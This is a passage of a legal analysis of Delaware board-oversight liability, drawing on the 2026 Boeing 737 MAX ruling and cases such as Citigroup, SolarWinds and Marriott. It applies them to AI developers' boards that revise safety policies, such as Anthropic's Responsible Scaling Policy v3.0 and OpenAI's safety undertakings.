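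The parties to the first Boeing suit settled in November 2021, and the court approved the terms the following March. The company received $237.5 million and agreed to reforms, which the Delaware Court of Chancery described in its 2026 opinion. The board created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, and a new safety organisation within the company reported to that committee and to the chief engineer. At least three directors had to have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing also separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

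The directors appear to have used these arrangements heavily. The board met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety each time. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received a register of safety and quality risks, reports on recent incidents, updates on the company's system for employee complaints, and special reports on subjects such as repairs to earlier defects. Under the incident-reporting rules, directors were to be told of a significant incident or regulatory action within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. The audit committee monitored compliance with aviation rules and with a 2021 agreement that had let Boeing avoid prosecution.

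On January 5, 2024, a panel known as a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Investigators found that the plane's fuselage had reached Boeing with defective rivets, and that workers had removed four bolts and opened the plug to reach the rivets. They replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts back. None of the workers had experience with door plugs, and they closed this one without a quality inspection or a record of what they had removed.

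The Federal Aviation Administration's audit listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, some of them at Boeing's supplier. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and accident investigators described "systemic nonconformance issues". Three public pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the theory that a company should face stiffer liability if it misbehaves, reforms and then fails again.

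Zurn dismissed the whole case on August 13, 2026. She applied the usual standard despite the earlier crashes, and held that the plaintiffs had not shown that a majority of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability for bad faith.

### Why the alleged warnings failed

The plaintiffs could not plausibly argue that Boeing had no oversight system, so they argued that the directors had ignored what they learned through it. Their 95 pages of alleged red flags came from routine reports and presentations over about three years. The defendants replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn agreed and rejected the alleged flags for three reasons. The reasons differed from report to report, which matters when comparing these reports with those made under an AI safety policy.

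Many of the reports described business risk. The directors knew that Boeing had a new and inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and was hiring in the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades", a phrase from one of the reports. They also knew that defective parts from suppliers needed repair and that delays forced employees to do some jobs out of sequence. These warnings were fairly close to the cause of the accident, since inexperienced workers had removed the bolts to repair a supplier's defect. The warnings did not support the claim against the directors because such conditions are lawful features of manufacturing, and how much risk to accept from them is a business judgment for the board. Zurn treated the board's production targets the same way.

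Other warnings never reached the directors in a clear enough form. The workers who closed the door plug had made no record of removing it, and the plaintiffs alleged that Boeing had a history of failing to keep such records, which federal rules require. But the board had seen only general references to regulators' letters and compliance actions. The plaintiffs connected these to removal records in hindsight, using language from a plea agreement Boeing signed in 2024.

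Zurn discussed false or mistaken "stamping" at more length. Boeing employees stamp a manufacturing step to show that they have completed it correctly, and the company relies on accurate records to certify that a plane can fly safely. The board's annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 listed stamping under a high-priority risk. Management described its new mandatory training, simpler instructions, better tools for tracking the work and search for root causes. It admitted in 2023 that the rate of noncompliance had stayed steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement.

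That admission did not make the reports a red flag. In Zurn's view, the directors had learned of a continuing risk that management was "working up and iteratively addressing", and nothing in the reports showed that the board had to step in. This is probably the most helpful part of the ruling for directors. The board knew of the problem, it concerned records that bear on safety, and two years of work had not reduced it, but management kept diagnosing it and trying new remedies.

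The remaining reports had no demonstrated link to the accident. They covered unapproved parts, weak control of tools, debris left inside aircraft, and alleged retaliation against employees who did safety certification work for the regulator.

### The report of debris above the control line

The debris report is the closest thing in the case to a breach of an AI company's safety threshold. Boeing tracked how many stray items that can damage an aircraft, such as tools and fasteners, its workers left in each plane, and it set an internal control line for the number. Presentations to the board showed that debris on both stored and newly built planes was above the line.

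Zurn rejected the debris reports because the plaintiffs had not alleged that debris contributed to the door plug accident, which missing bolts caused, or to any other recent safety incident. They had shown at most that debris can be dangerous in general. She did not hold that exceeding a company's own limit is never a red flag, though a defence lawyer might cite her decision to argue that.

She therefore did not need to decide how much weight a breach of an internal limit deserves. She grouped the debris reports with updates on "potential noncompliance risks" rather than dismissing them as mere business risk. If debris had jammed a control cable and brought down a plane, the missing link would have been present, and the directors would have needed another defence. They had a plausible one, because management had told them about better tools, stricter clean-up rules, and a programme in which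 staff hid debris on planes to see whether inspectors found it. Under the reasoning about stamping, that might have been enough.

AI safety thresholds are usually tied to particular harms, so directors will less often be protected by the lack of a link between what was reported to them and the harm that followed. Suppose a board learns that a model has crossed the company's threshold for helping to make biological weapons, and that the required safeguards are not ready. If someone then uses the model to make a biological weapon, the report plainly matches the harm. If the disaster is a cyberattack instead, the directors can use Boeing's argument that the two are not linked.

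### Yellow flags and red flags

Zurn borrowed the term "yellow flag" from a 2016 ruling about Capital One, whose directors had received regular reports on a compliance problem for more than three years. Directors who see a yellow flag can use their judgment about what more to do, if anything, but they must respond to a red flag.

The ruling gives no formula for when a yellow flag becomes a red one. Yim, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, suggest that directors consider whether a report involves breaking the law, how large the harm could be, whether it threatens lives or only the company's money, whether other warnings point to the same problem, and how far management is dealing with it. Most reports under an AI safety policy would look yellow on the first question, because the policy goes well beyond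 what any statute requires, but red on the size of the harm and the threat to life.

The response to a reported risk can matter as much as the risk itself. A quarterly report that a safeguard fails in 4% of tests, with a named engineer working on it and a deadline in March, resembles Boeing's stamping reports. If the next three reports give the same figure and a new deadline each time, with no new diagnosis or remedy, the resemblance weakens. If management tells the board that it has stopped work on the safeguard because the fix would delay a product, the report starts to resemble the warning in *Brewer v. Turner*, although the Regions directors in that case were delaying the end of an illegal practice.

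Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight* (2026) advises companies to decide in advance which facts call for board action and which need only monitoring. A good safety policy already does some of this. If directors adopt one that requires them to act when a model crosses a threshold, they can no longer treat that event as routine, but they can more easily justify monitoring alone when results are well below the threshold.

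### How lawyers have read the ruling

Most of the early commentary came from firms that advise or defend companies, and it was favourable. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), whose firm represented Boeing and the other defendants, pointed out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that detailed board records can help defend against an oversight claim. Wachtell Lipton (2026) called a documented good-faith effort to monitor the company "a bulwark against Caremark liability". Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) concluded more broadly in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that bad faith is still difficult to plead, even after an event that makes headlines.

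These firms' reading of the opinion is fair, although they have an interest in reassuring directors. Zurn relied repeatedly on the reports and on management's responses to them, and she expressed concern that the plaintiffs' theory would penalise boards for informing themselves. Treating candid reports as proof of disloyalty would give directors a reason to ask for fewer of them.

Yim and colleagues, who also practise at a firm that advises companies, are more cautious. They think the ruling takes a narrower view of oversight liability than other recent cases, and they contrast it with *Brewer*, the overdraft-fee case. The facts explain much of the difference. The *Brewer* plaintiffs cited two sources who said the bank had delayed for the sake of revenue. Boeing's board had spent years rebuilding its safety system, and the plaintiffs there offered no specific facts to support their claim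 that it had knowingly put profit ahead of the law. But Yim and colleagues also see a difference in tone. Directors cannot know which judge will hear a case, so they would be unwise to assume that every judge would be as patient with two years of flat results as this one.

A sceptic could object that the ruling lets management downgrade a red flag to a yellow one by attaching a plan to it. Boeing's managers always had a plan, yet stamping did not improve. Under Delaware law, however, a failed effort still counts as an effort, and bad faith requires directors to know that they are not doing their duty. The law therefore protects directors largely regardless of whether the product is safe.

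Companies have lately had more choice about which state's law governs their directors, and other states have been trying to attract them by arguing that Delaware is too hard on boards. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes the ruling as particularly significant for that reason. It also notes that Zurn had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court and decided the case while sitting temporarily on her former court. Her ruling is still a trial-court decision, and the Supreme Court could decline to follow it in a later case.

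Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reported the dismissal. Appeals to the Delaware Supreme Court are normally due within thirty days of the final judgment, and no report of an appeal had appeared by early December 2026. Separate federal claims over what Boeing told investors about safety are still pending, but Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reported that the investors in one suit can no longer proceed as a class.

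### How far the Boeing ruling helps an AI developer

Boeing agreed to most of these reforms to settle a lawsuit. Zurn did not discount them for that reason, and a board that adopts a safety policy without such pressure should get at least as much credit, since the legal question is what the directors were trying to do. But the settlement also required Boeing to keep the committee and its reports going. An AI company's board can let a voluntary policy lapse, and if it does, gaps in the minutes would count against the directors.

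A more important difference is that Boeing's reforms were mainly committees, experts and reporting duties, not a board vote on a document setting out how much danger the company would accept. The ruling therefore supports board adoption only to the extent that adoption leads to the same kind of attention. Anthropic's policy, with its quarterly updates and prompt notices of serious breaches, would produce many of the records that helped Boeing's directors. A policy that the board approved once and never discussed again would produce one set of minutes and a public statement that the directors considered the subject important. Those directors could be worse off than if they had never voted, for much the same reason that Boeing's directors were hurt by their own public claims in the first case.

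The vote can still help by giving managers clear instructions about what to bring to the board and making it harder for a busy chief executive to drop the subject from the agenda. Debevoise notes that formal board papers have also become more important to both sides since the 2025 amendments to section 220. Directors who discuss safety thoroughly but informally have little to show a judge. Debevoise credits Boeing's papers with recording each risk, its diagnosis, the person responsible for it and the response. A director who wants the same protection could refuse to accept a safety report that lacks those details.

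Federal rules cover the design, manufacture and maintenance of aircraft, so Boeing's board was monitoring compliance with law, the usual subject of an oversight claim. The comparison with AI is harder because much of what an AI safety framework covers is not yet subject to any statute. Directors of an AI developer therefore start with less exposure, and adopting a policy can reduce their liability by less. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling in which the judge said that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that might. A board that knowingly ignored a real chance of mass deaths might qualify.

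Regulators also gave Boeing's directors a source of information outside the company. An aviation inspector can contradict a manager who says a problem is under control. Directors of an AI developer depend more on tests the company designs and runs itself, so a reassuring plan from management is harder to check. An outside reviewer who reports to the board would help find mistakes and show that the directors did not simply take management's word.

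The accidents that safety frameworks address could also be far worse than a door plug blowout. Yim and colleagues list the minor injuries among the facts that distinguish the Boeing case from cases that survived a motion to dismiss. Zurn's test for a red flag does not include the number of victims, and judges are not supposed to infer bad faith from a bad outcome. But a judge must still decide which inferences from the minutes are reasonable, and might be less willing to see two years of steady failure as patient management if the failure had killed thousands of people. Directors who rely on the Boeing ruling should therefore want their minutes to show why they thought the remedy was adequate for a risk of that size.

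## When a decision to loosen the policy is protected

A board that openly changes a safety rule is in a better legal position than one that keeps the rule and lets the company break it, even if the product ends up the same. Suppose two developers have each promised to run forty biological-weapons tests before every release, and engineers at both come to think that half the tests are redundant. At the first company, the directors read the engineers' analysis, ask an outside biologist to check it, and vote to cut the number to twenty. At the second, staff run only twenty without asking the board. The directors learn this from a quarterly report, and nobody changes the policy.

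If someone later misuses a model from the first company, its directors can point to a decision that courts presume valid under the business judgment rule. The second board made no decision for the rule to protect. Its directors may say that they also thought the tests were redundant, but if the minutes don't record that view, a stockholder can argue that they knew of a breach and ignored it.

When a board records an exception for a single release, the directors have made a decision, so the presumption can apply. But the published policy still commits the company to forty tests, and if the board leaves it uncorrected, the company could be accused of misleading people.

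### Why courts defer to choices about risk

In the 2009 Citigroup case, stockholders accused the directors of a bank that had lost billions of dollars of ignoring signs that the subprime mortgage market was collapsing. The trial judge dismissed the oversight claims, reasoning that it is "almost impossible for a court, in hindsight" to tell whether directors evaluated a risk properly. The Delaware Court of Chancery relied on that passage in its 2026 Boeing opinion. It also quoted a case decided after Citigroup that called business risks "shades of gray" and legal compliance black and white.

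A 2023 ruling about McDonald's applies the same deference, under the business judgment rule, to how directors respond to a warning. Stockholders alleged that the board had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge accepted that warnings had reached the directors, but he dismissed the claims against them because they had worked with management on new training and policies.

A board that learns the company keeps missing a safety commitment can pay for the missing work, delay a product, or conclude that the commitment was a mistake and rewrite it. Rewriting is the riskiest response because it may remove the warning without removing the danger. If the company's filter for questions about biological weapons keeps failing, directors who repeal the requirement to have one should be able to explain what will replace it or why no replacement is needed.

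Boeing's production targets closely resemble an AI developer's release schedule. The stockholders argued that the board had approved a schedule the factories could not meet safely or legally. Vice Chancellor Zurn answered that setting monthly production goals and overseeing the ordinary risks of meeting them are business decisions, which courts presume directors make in good faith. The stockholders had not claimed that the targets themselves broke any law.

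The company's documents also undercut the accusation. In April 2022, management planned to reach a production rate of thirty-eight 737 MAX jets a month by the end of the year. A presentation that December rated staffing, quality and the supply chain as yellow or red risks, and management moved the target to the middle of 2023. A developer that delays launches when safety tests go badly could defend itself in the same way. The comparison would be less useful to a developer that repeatedly weakens its safeguards to meet its launch dates.

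Boards also have wide discretion over the pace of safety work. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *City of Detroit Police & Fire Ret. Sys. v. Hamrock* (2022) concerned the directors of NiSource, a gas utility whose pipes caused explosions and fires north of Boston in 2018. The company had been phasing in a new pipeline safety management system and had not finished. The court dismissed the suit, so the unfinished programme was not enough to establish bad faith.

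These rulings fit a decision to postpone a planned safeguard better than a decision to remove one already in use, because NiSource was adding protections slowly. Removing a safeguard makes the product less safe than it was. The business judgment rule applies to that decision too, but the directors will need a better explanation for it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example so far of a deliberate loosening. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's earlier commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI, read that earlier commitment as one to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

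Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy at the same time. It moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It kept its existing safeguards and added the regular Risk Reports and the roadmap of safety goals.

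The pause commitment always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's earlier versions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The directors therefore gave up a promise that the company could already have suspended in some circumstances, which makes their decision easier to defend as rational.

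Version 3.0 also keeps some conditional promises to delay. Under an appendix, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also do so if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic does not yet match them.

### The reasons Anthropic published

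In the policy's introduction, Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a more commercial version of the argument to *TIME*, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

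Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had been pushing for it for about a year, gives a much fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protections by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's products so tightly that the effect would be similar.

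He also thought the old policy was distorting the company's judgment. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to stop or slow down, which would badly hurt the business with little public benefit that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the incentive to make them.

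A judge would find it hard to second-guess a board's reading of the evidence Karnofsky describes. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that its model added little to the risk of chemical or biological attacks. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company's own specialists cannot settle the question after that much work, a court has good reason to follow *Citigroup* and leave it to the board.

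Karnofsky's candour could also help a plaintiff, because his post describes a company that expected to fall short of its own rules and changed them first. He writes that he looks for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". But a board that foresees an unworkable commitment and replaces it before breaking it has done what the business judgment rule is meant to encourage. The post would be much more damaging if Anthropic had already crossed a threshold and kept quiet about it.

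### What is known about the board's role

According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of *TIME*'s report, the board approved the rewrite unanimously. That helps the directors, because the policy requires board approval for changes and no director is known to have opposed this one.

Anthropic has not published the minutes of the vote or the papers the directors received, so outsiders do not know how long the board discussed the rewrite, whether it heard from anyone opposed to it, what the Long-Term Benefit Trust advised, or whether any director declared a conflict. The remark about no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which Semafor attributed to a board member, came from Karnofsky, an employee who wrote that his views were his own. His reasons may also have been the board's, but a court would want evidence of that from the board's own papers.

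A stockholder could probably obtain those papers under section 220. Anthropic's (2026) version history lists four further revisions by July 8, 2026, each of which needed the board's approval, so she would have several sets to request. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but directors who face frequent amendments are tempted to approve the next one without reading it closely.

In late November, Anthropic delayed a model although no commitment required it to. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay in January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Amodei (2026) announced the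 delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

The delay makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's leaders gave up on caution when they dropped the pause commitment. It is weaker evidence of the directors' reasons in February, because it came nine months later and the decision was reportedly the chief executive's. Six weeks is also far shorter than the pause Karnofsky feared. The business judgment rule would protect the delay as well as the loosening, so stockholders who sued over lost sales would have little chance of recovering the loss from the directors.

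### What a protective record contains

The most useful board papers let the directors test management's proposal. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. The expert can be an employee of the company. But if the directors hear only from an adviser who has campaigned for the change, a plaintiff will argue that they heard one side. Asking an outside specialist to find the proposal's weaknesses would help to answer that argument.

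The board papers should also describe the alternatives. In his post, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it had to invoke the escape clause, or published the new one as its plan for that moment. He thought this would leave staff with two incompatible plans, and that a last-minute change would send competitors a worse signal. Williams and Freund suggest measures that would have limited the loosening, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability. The directors need not have adopted any of these, but a note on why they rejected them would show that they had considered more than one course.

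For a decision like this one, minutes that record an objection and the answer to it are good evidence that the directors understood what they were giving up, although lawyers sometimes prefer to leave disagreement out because a plaintiff can quote it. There were plenty of objections to record. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions relying on the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when it would be dangerous.

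Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. Board minutes that recorded a similar change of mind would be more persuasive than a unanimous vote alone.

Directors should declare their personal interests before they vote. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister and has served on the board. Commenters on his post complained about the family's financial stake in the company. These ties don't make the decision improper, but a court would be more reassured by minutes showing that the board acknowledged them and that directors without such ties examined the proposal for themselves.

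Finally, the board should record its reasons, and they should match the ones the company publishes. California law may require the company to publish its reasons for a material change. The recorded reasons should cover each part of the loosening. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear risks from its categories without explanation. They guess that Anthropic now thinks those risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. That would be a good reason, but a judge could give the directors credit for it only if they had considered it.

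### Decisions that lose the presumption

The presumption applies only if most of the directors have no personal stake in the decision. A director whose bonus depends on releasing a model by June has a stake in a vote to drop a test that would delay the release until September. So does an investor's representative on the board if the investor would profit from the release in a way other stockholders would not. Owning stock seldom counts as a personal stake, because the director gains or loses along with the other stockholders.

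Investor pressure is less likely to count as a stake. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, expects the Trust's side to back off if investors strongly object to its plans. A plaintiff might argue that these directors approved a loosening to keep their seats, but Delaware courts rarely treat wanting to stay on the board as a disabling interest.

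Directors also lose the presumption if they vote without informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after hearing a twenty-minute oral presentation and without reading the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors were grossly negligent. Delaware passed its exculpation statute the following year, so directors who did the same today would probably owe no damages. They would still lose the court's deference, and a stockholder might persuade a judge to order a new vote.

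Directors can easily miss important changes to an AI safety policy, because those changes can be in its definitions. The nineteen-page Version 3.0 replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with a single, higher one, which removed a requirement the company would have reached sooner. A director who had read only a summary about competition and pausing could have missed that change. The safest document for a board to read is a comparison of the old and new texts that plainly explains what each deletion allows the company to do.

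A change made to hide or excuse a known breach is not entitled to deference either. Suppose the directors learn in March that the company released a model in January without a required test, and in April they delete the requirement. The deletion applies only from April, so the January release is still a breach. If the directors deleted the requirement so that the next report would show no violations, they acted for a purpose other than advancing the company's interests, which the Delaware Supreme Court has given as an example of bad faith.

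A board can also learn from a breach that its rule was wrong, so repealing the rule afterward does not prove a cover-up. A court would look at what else the directors did. It could easily believe they acted in good faith if they ordered the missing test for the January model, disclosed the lapse and then repealed the rule for reasons that would have made sense even without the breach. Plaintiffs could quote as a standard Anthropic's promise to try to avoid making its roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The promise covers only the roadmap and is not absolute, but a board that weakened a goal just after missing it would have to explain why.

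Directors have no discretion to break the law for profit. The leading case is *In re Massey Energy* (2011), which followed an explosion that killed twenty-nine coal miners. The stockholders alleged that the chief executive dominated the board, knowingly flouted mine-safety laws, and chose to put miners at risk to save money. The court found these claims plausible and explained that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware company while knowingly having it seek profit by breaking the law.

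Zurn thought Boeing's conduct was far from Massey's, and a vote to loosen a voluntary safety policy would usually be even further from it. But some of the policy's requirements may also be legal duties. If a statute requires incident reports, a board could not vote to stop filing them on the ground that the fines cost less than the staff. Anthropic keeps its plans for complying with such statutes in separate documents, so it can change the voluntary policy without changing those plans. Directors should still have a lawyer confirm that no statute requires the step they are about to delete.

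### Public benefit corporations and competition

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can loosen a safety policy to keep up with competitors, since protecting the company's position is a normal business purpose. The board of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must, under section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits over the long term.

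The statute strongly protects directors. A director making a balancing decision satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give her a conflict for this purpose. If she has no conflict, failing to balance the interests properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies the exculpation clause, unless the charter provides otherwise. The statute also gives people outside the company no right to enforce the balance in their own interest.

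This protection very probably covers a loosening for competitive reasons. Stockholders' financial interests are one of the three things the board must weigh, so losing customers to a competitor is a legitimate consideration. Anthropic can also tie competition to its public benefit through its argument that falling behind would make the world less safe. Reasonable people dispute that argument, but directors do not have to be right. Williams and Freund, who criticise parts of the rewrite, largely accept the justification for it, which makes it difficult to claim that nobody of sound judgment could approve the change.

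The directors do have to balance all three interests. If the papers for a vote contained a revenue forecast and nothing about the people a weaker safeguard might harm, a plaintiff could argue that the board had ignored two of the three interests and so was not informed about them. An extreme loosening, such as removing all protection against biological weapons to save a few weeks, could also fail the sound-judgment test, because it would be hard to find a sensible person who would defend it.

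### OpenAI's rule on safety decisions

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have less freedom on questions of safety and security. When the company restructured in October 2025, it gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and had the power to challenge the restructuring. Under those undertakings, directors deciding such questions may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests.

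Weakening the Preparedness Framework is almost certainly a safety question. If OpenAI's board loosened it because a competitor was winning customers, the directors would be relying on a reason they had agreed not to consider on such questions. Courts do not defer to a board that exceeds its authority under the company's charter, so to the extent that the charter contains this restriction, a decision to loosen the framework for commercial reasons would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Directors who knew of the restriction and disregarded it could also face a claim of bad faith. If the restriction existed only in the undertakings, the attorneys general could enforce it, but a stockholder would have a harder case.

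The directors might have a counter-argument under Section 365, which requires them to balance three interests, including the stockholders'. They could claim that a charter cannot remove one of those interests. No court has decided the point. The argument would be awkward for directors whose company accepted the restriction to get its restructuring approved.

The rule still allows some competitive reasons. OpenAI's directors could decide that a safeguard does little to reduce the risk to the public once a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without one, because anyone with bad intentions will use the competitor's. They could also adopt Anthropic's reasoning that a safety-minded developer does more good at the frontier than behind it. A less convincing argument is that the mission needs money, so anything that protects revenue serves the mission. If a court accepted that argument,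 the rule would exclude almost nothing.

Much would therefore depend on which reason the directors actually had. A plaintiff would search the board papers for sales figures, and even one slide of revenue forecasts in a presentation on a safety vote would help her. OpenAI's directors would be wise to keep commercial forecasts out of those papers and, where possible, to decide the safety question at a separate meeting. Separate papers would not protect them, though, if their emails or testimony showed that revenue was the real reason.

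Gioino reports that safety-related decisions at OpenAI can also be vetoed by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's approval of a looser policy would be useful evidence of good faith, especially if it came from members who sit only on the Foundation's board. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the approval may be less independent than it appears.

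These terms may not be permanent. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. If they agreed to lift the restriction and the company amended its charter to match, OpenAI's directors could weigh competition openly, as Anthropic's can.

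## Whether breaking the company's own policy breaks the law

On a third view, the board's vote matters very little, although the arguments for higher and lower liability both assume it matters a good deal. Oversight claims follow unlawful conduct, so a director's exposure depends on whether the company broke the law and whether she knew, regardless of who approved the safety policy.

The best support for this view is Zharov's *In Search of the Caremark Junction* (2023). He argues that an oversight claim cannot succeed unless the company first faced some legal liability or potentially breached a binding regulation. He also quotes a 2022 article by Adi Libson and Gideon Parchomovsky, who found that courts had granted every motion to dismiss in cases about commercial risk.

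Suppose again that staff skip half of the biological-weapons tests, and the directors learn of it and do nothing. If no statute requires the tests, the directors have at worst made a bad business decision. They face liability if a statute does require the tests, even if executives wrote the policy and the board never voted on it. A board vote would affect only how easily a stockholder could prove what the directors knew.

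The case law mostly supports this view, though judges have left open the possibility that extreme facts could lead to a different result. But directors can rely on it less than they once could, because lawmakers have begun to require developers to follow their own safety policies.

### Legal risk and business risk

Delaware judges distinguish legal risk, the danger that a company will break a statute or regulation, from business risk, the danger that a lawful plan will turn out badly. Directors may accept as much business risk as they honestly think worthwhile, but they may not choose to break the law for profit, which was the accusation in the Massey mining case. Two suits over computer hacking show how judges apply this distinction to a serious but lightly regulated danger.

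SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks that needed access to customers' systems. Hackers hid malicious code in updates to the company's main product, and customers installed it. The attack, which came to light in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value.

The directors had paid little attention to cybersecurity. According to the stockholders, the full board did not discuss it once in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the attack. One committee heard a briefing in February 2019 but never held the further discussion it had planned. The company also used the password "solarwinds123" for about two years, though nobody told the board.

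In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al.* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by SolarWinds stockholders. He agreed that cybersecurity is mission-critical for an online software company, but found that the stockholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds itself broke the law. Unless a statute or regulation settles the matter, how much effort a company puts into keeping criminals out is a business decision.

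The stockholders relied on guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission and a guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock held that neither was positive law on cybersecurity. The Commission's guidance covered what companies disclose about cybersecurity, not how they manage it, and the stockholders had not claimed that the exchange's guide was binding.

The stockholders' argument based on the company's own rules also failed, and it is the part of the case most similar to a breach of an AI safety policy. The audit committee's charter required its members to discuss cybersecurity with management, and the stockholders alleged that they never did. The company later produced minutes of one such discussion, but Glasscock said the minutes would not change the outcome. He thought the committees' work looked "far from ideal" in hindsight, but he saw carelessness in it rather than bad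 faith.

SolarWinds is good authority that directors do not act in bad faith merely because they fail to do what a company document tells them to do. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal, according to *The Ungovernable Machine*, a 2026 Stanford Law School post about boards and self-improving AI. But the document in that case was a committee charter, which is vaguer than a safety policy with numbered thresholds, and nobody had told the board that the committee was neglecting it. A board that receives written notice of a breach is in a worse position.

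Marriott's directors had more warning. The hotel company bought a competitor, Starwood, in 2016. In February 2017 the directors learned that Starwood's brand standards did not require compliance with the payment-card industry's security rules. Managers promised to start fixing the problems immediately, but the board did not hear about their progress for a year. In September 2018 the company found malware in Starwood's reservation system and later learned that intruders had accessed customers' data.

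Vice Chancellor Will dismissed that suit as well, in a 2021 opinion. Financial institutions impose the card-security rules through their contracts with merchants, so a company that breaks them has not broken the law. Will held that failing to meet a non-binding industry standard is different from knowingly letting a company violate positive law. An AI developer's directors could make the same point about the voluntary risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. According to the Stanford Law School post, this framework is guidance, not law, but judges will probably consult it when deciding whether a board had any reasonable system at all.

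The Marriott stockholders also invoked the Federal Trade Commission Act, which is binding law. This argument failed because they had not alleged that the directors knew what the Commission required or knew that Marriott was falling short of it. Will treated an £18.4 million fine from Britain's data-protection regulator the same way, because the complaint offered no particular facts suggesting that the directors had knowingly allowed a violation. She did not object that the law was foreign.

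An oversight claim therefore needs a breach of law and a director who knew about it. At an AI developer, a report that staff skipped a test is less dangerous to the directors than a report that also states the law required the test. Going without legal advice does not make directors safer, though, because a board that arranges never to hear about violations risks a no-system claim.

### When a business risk might be enough

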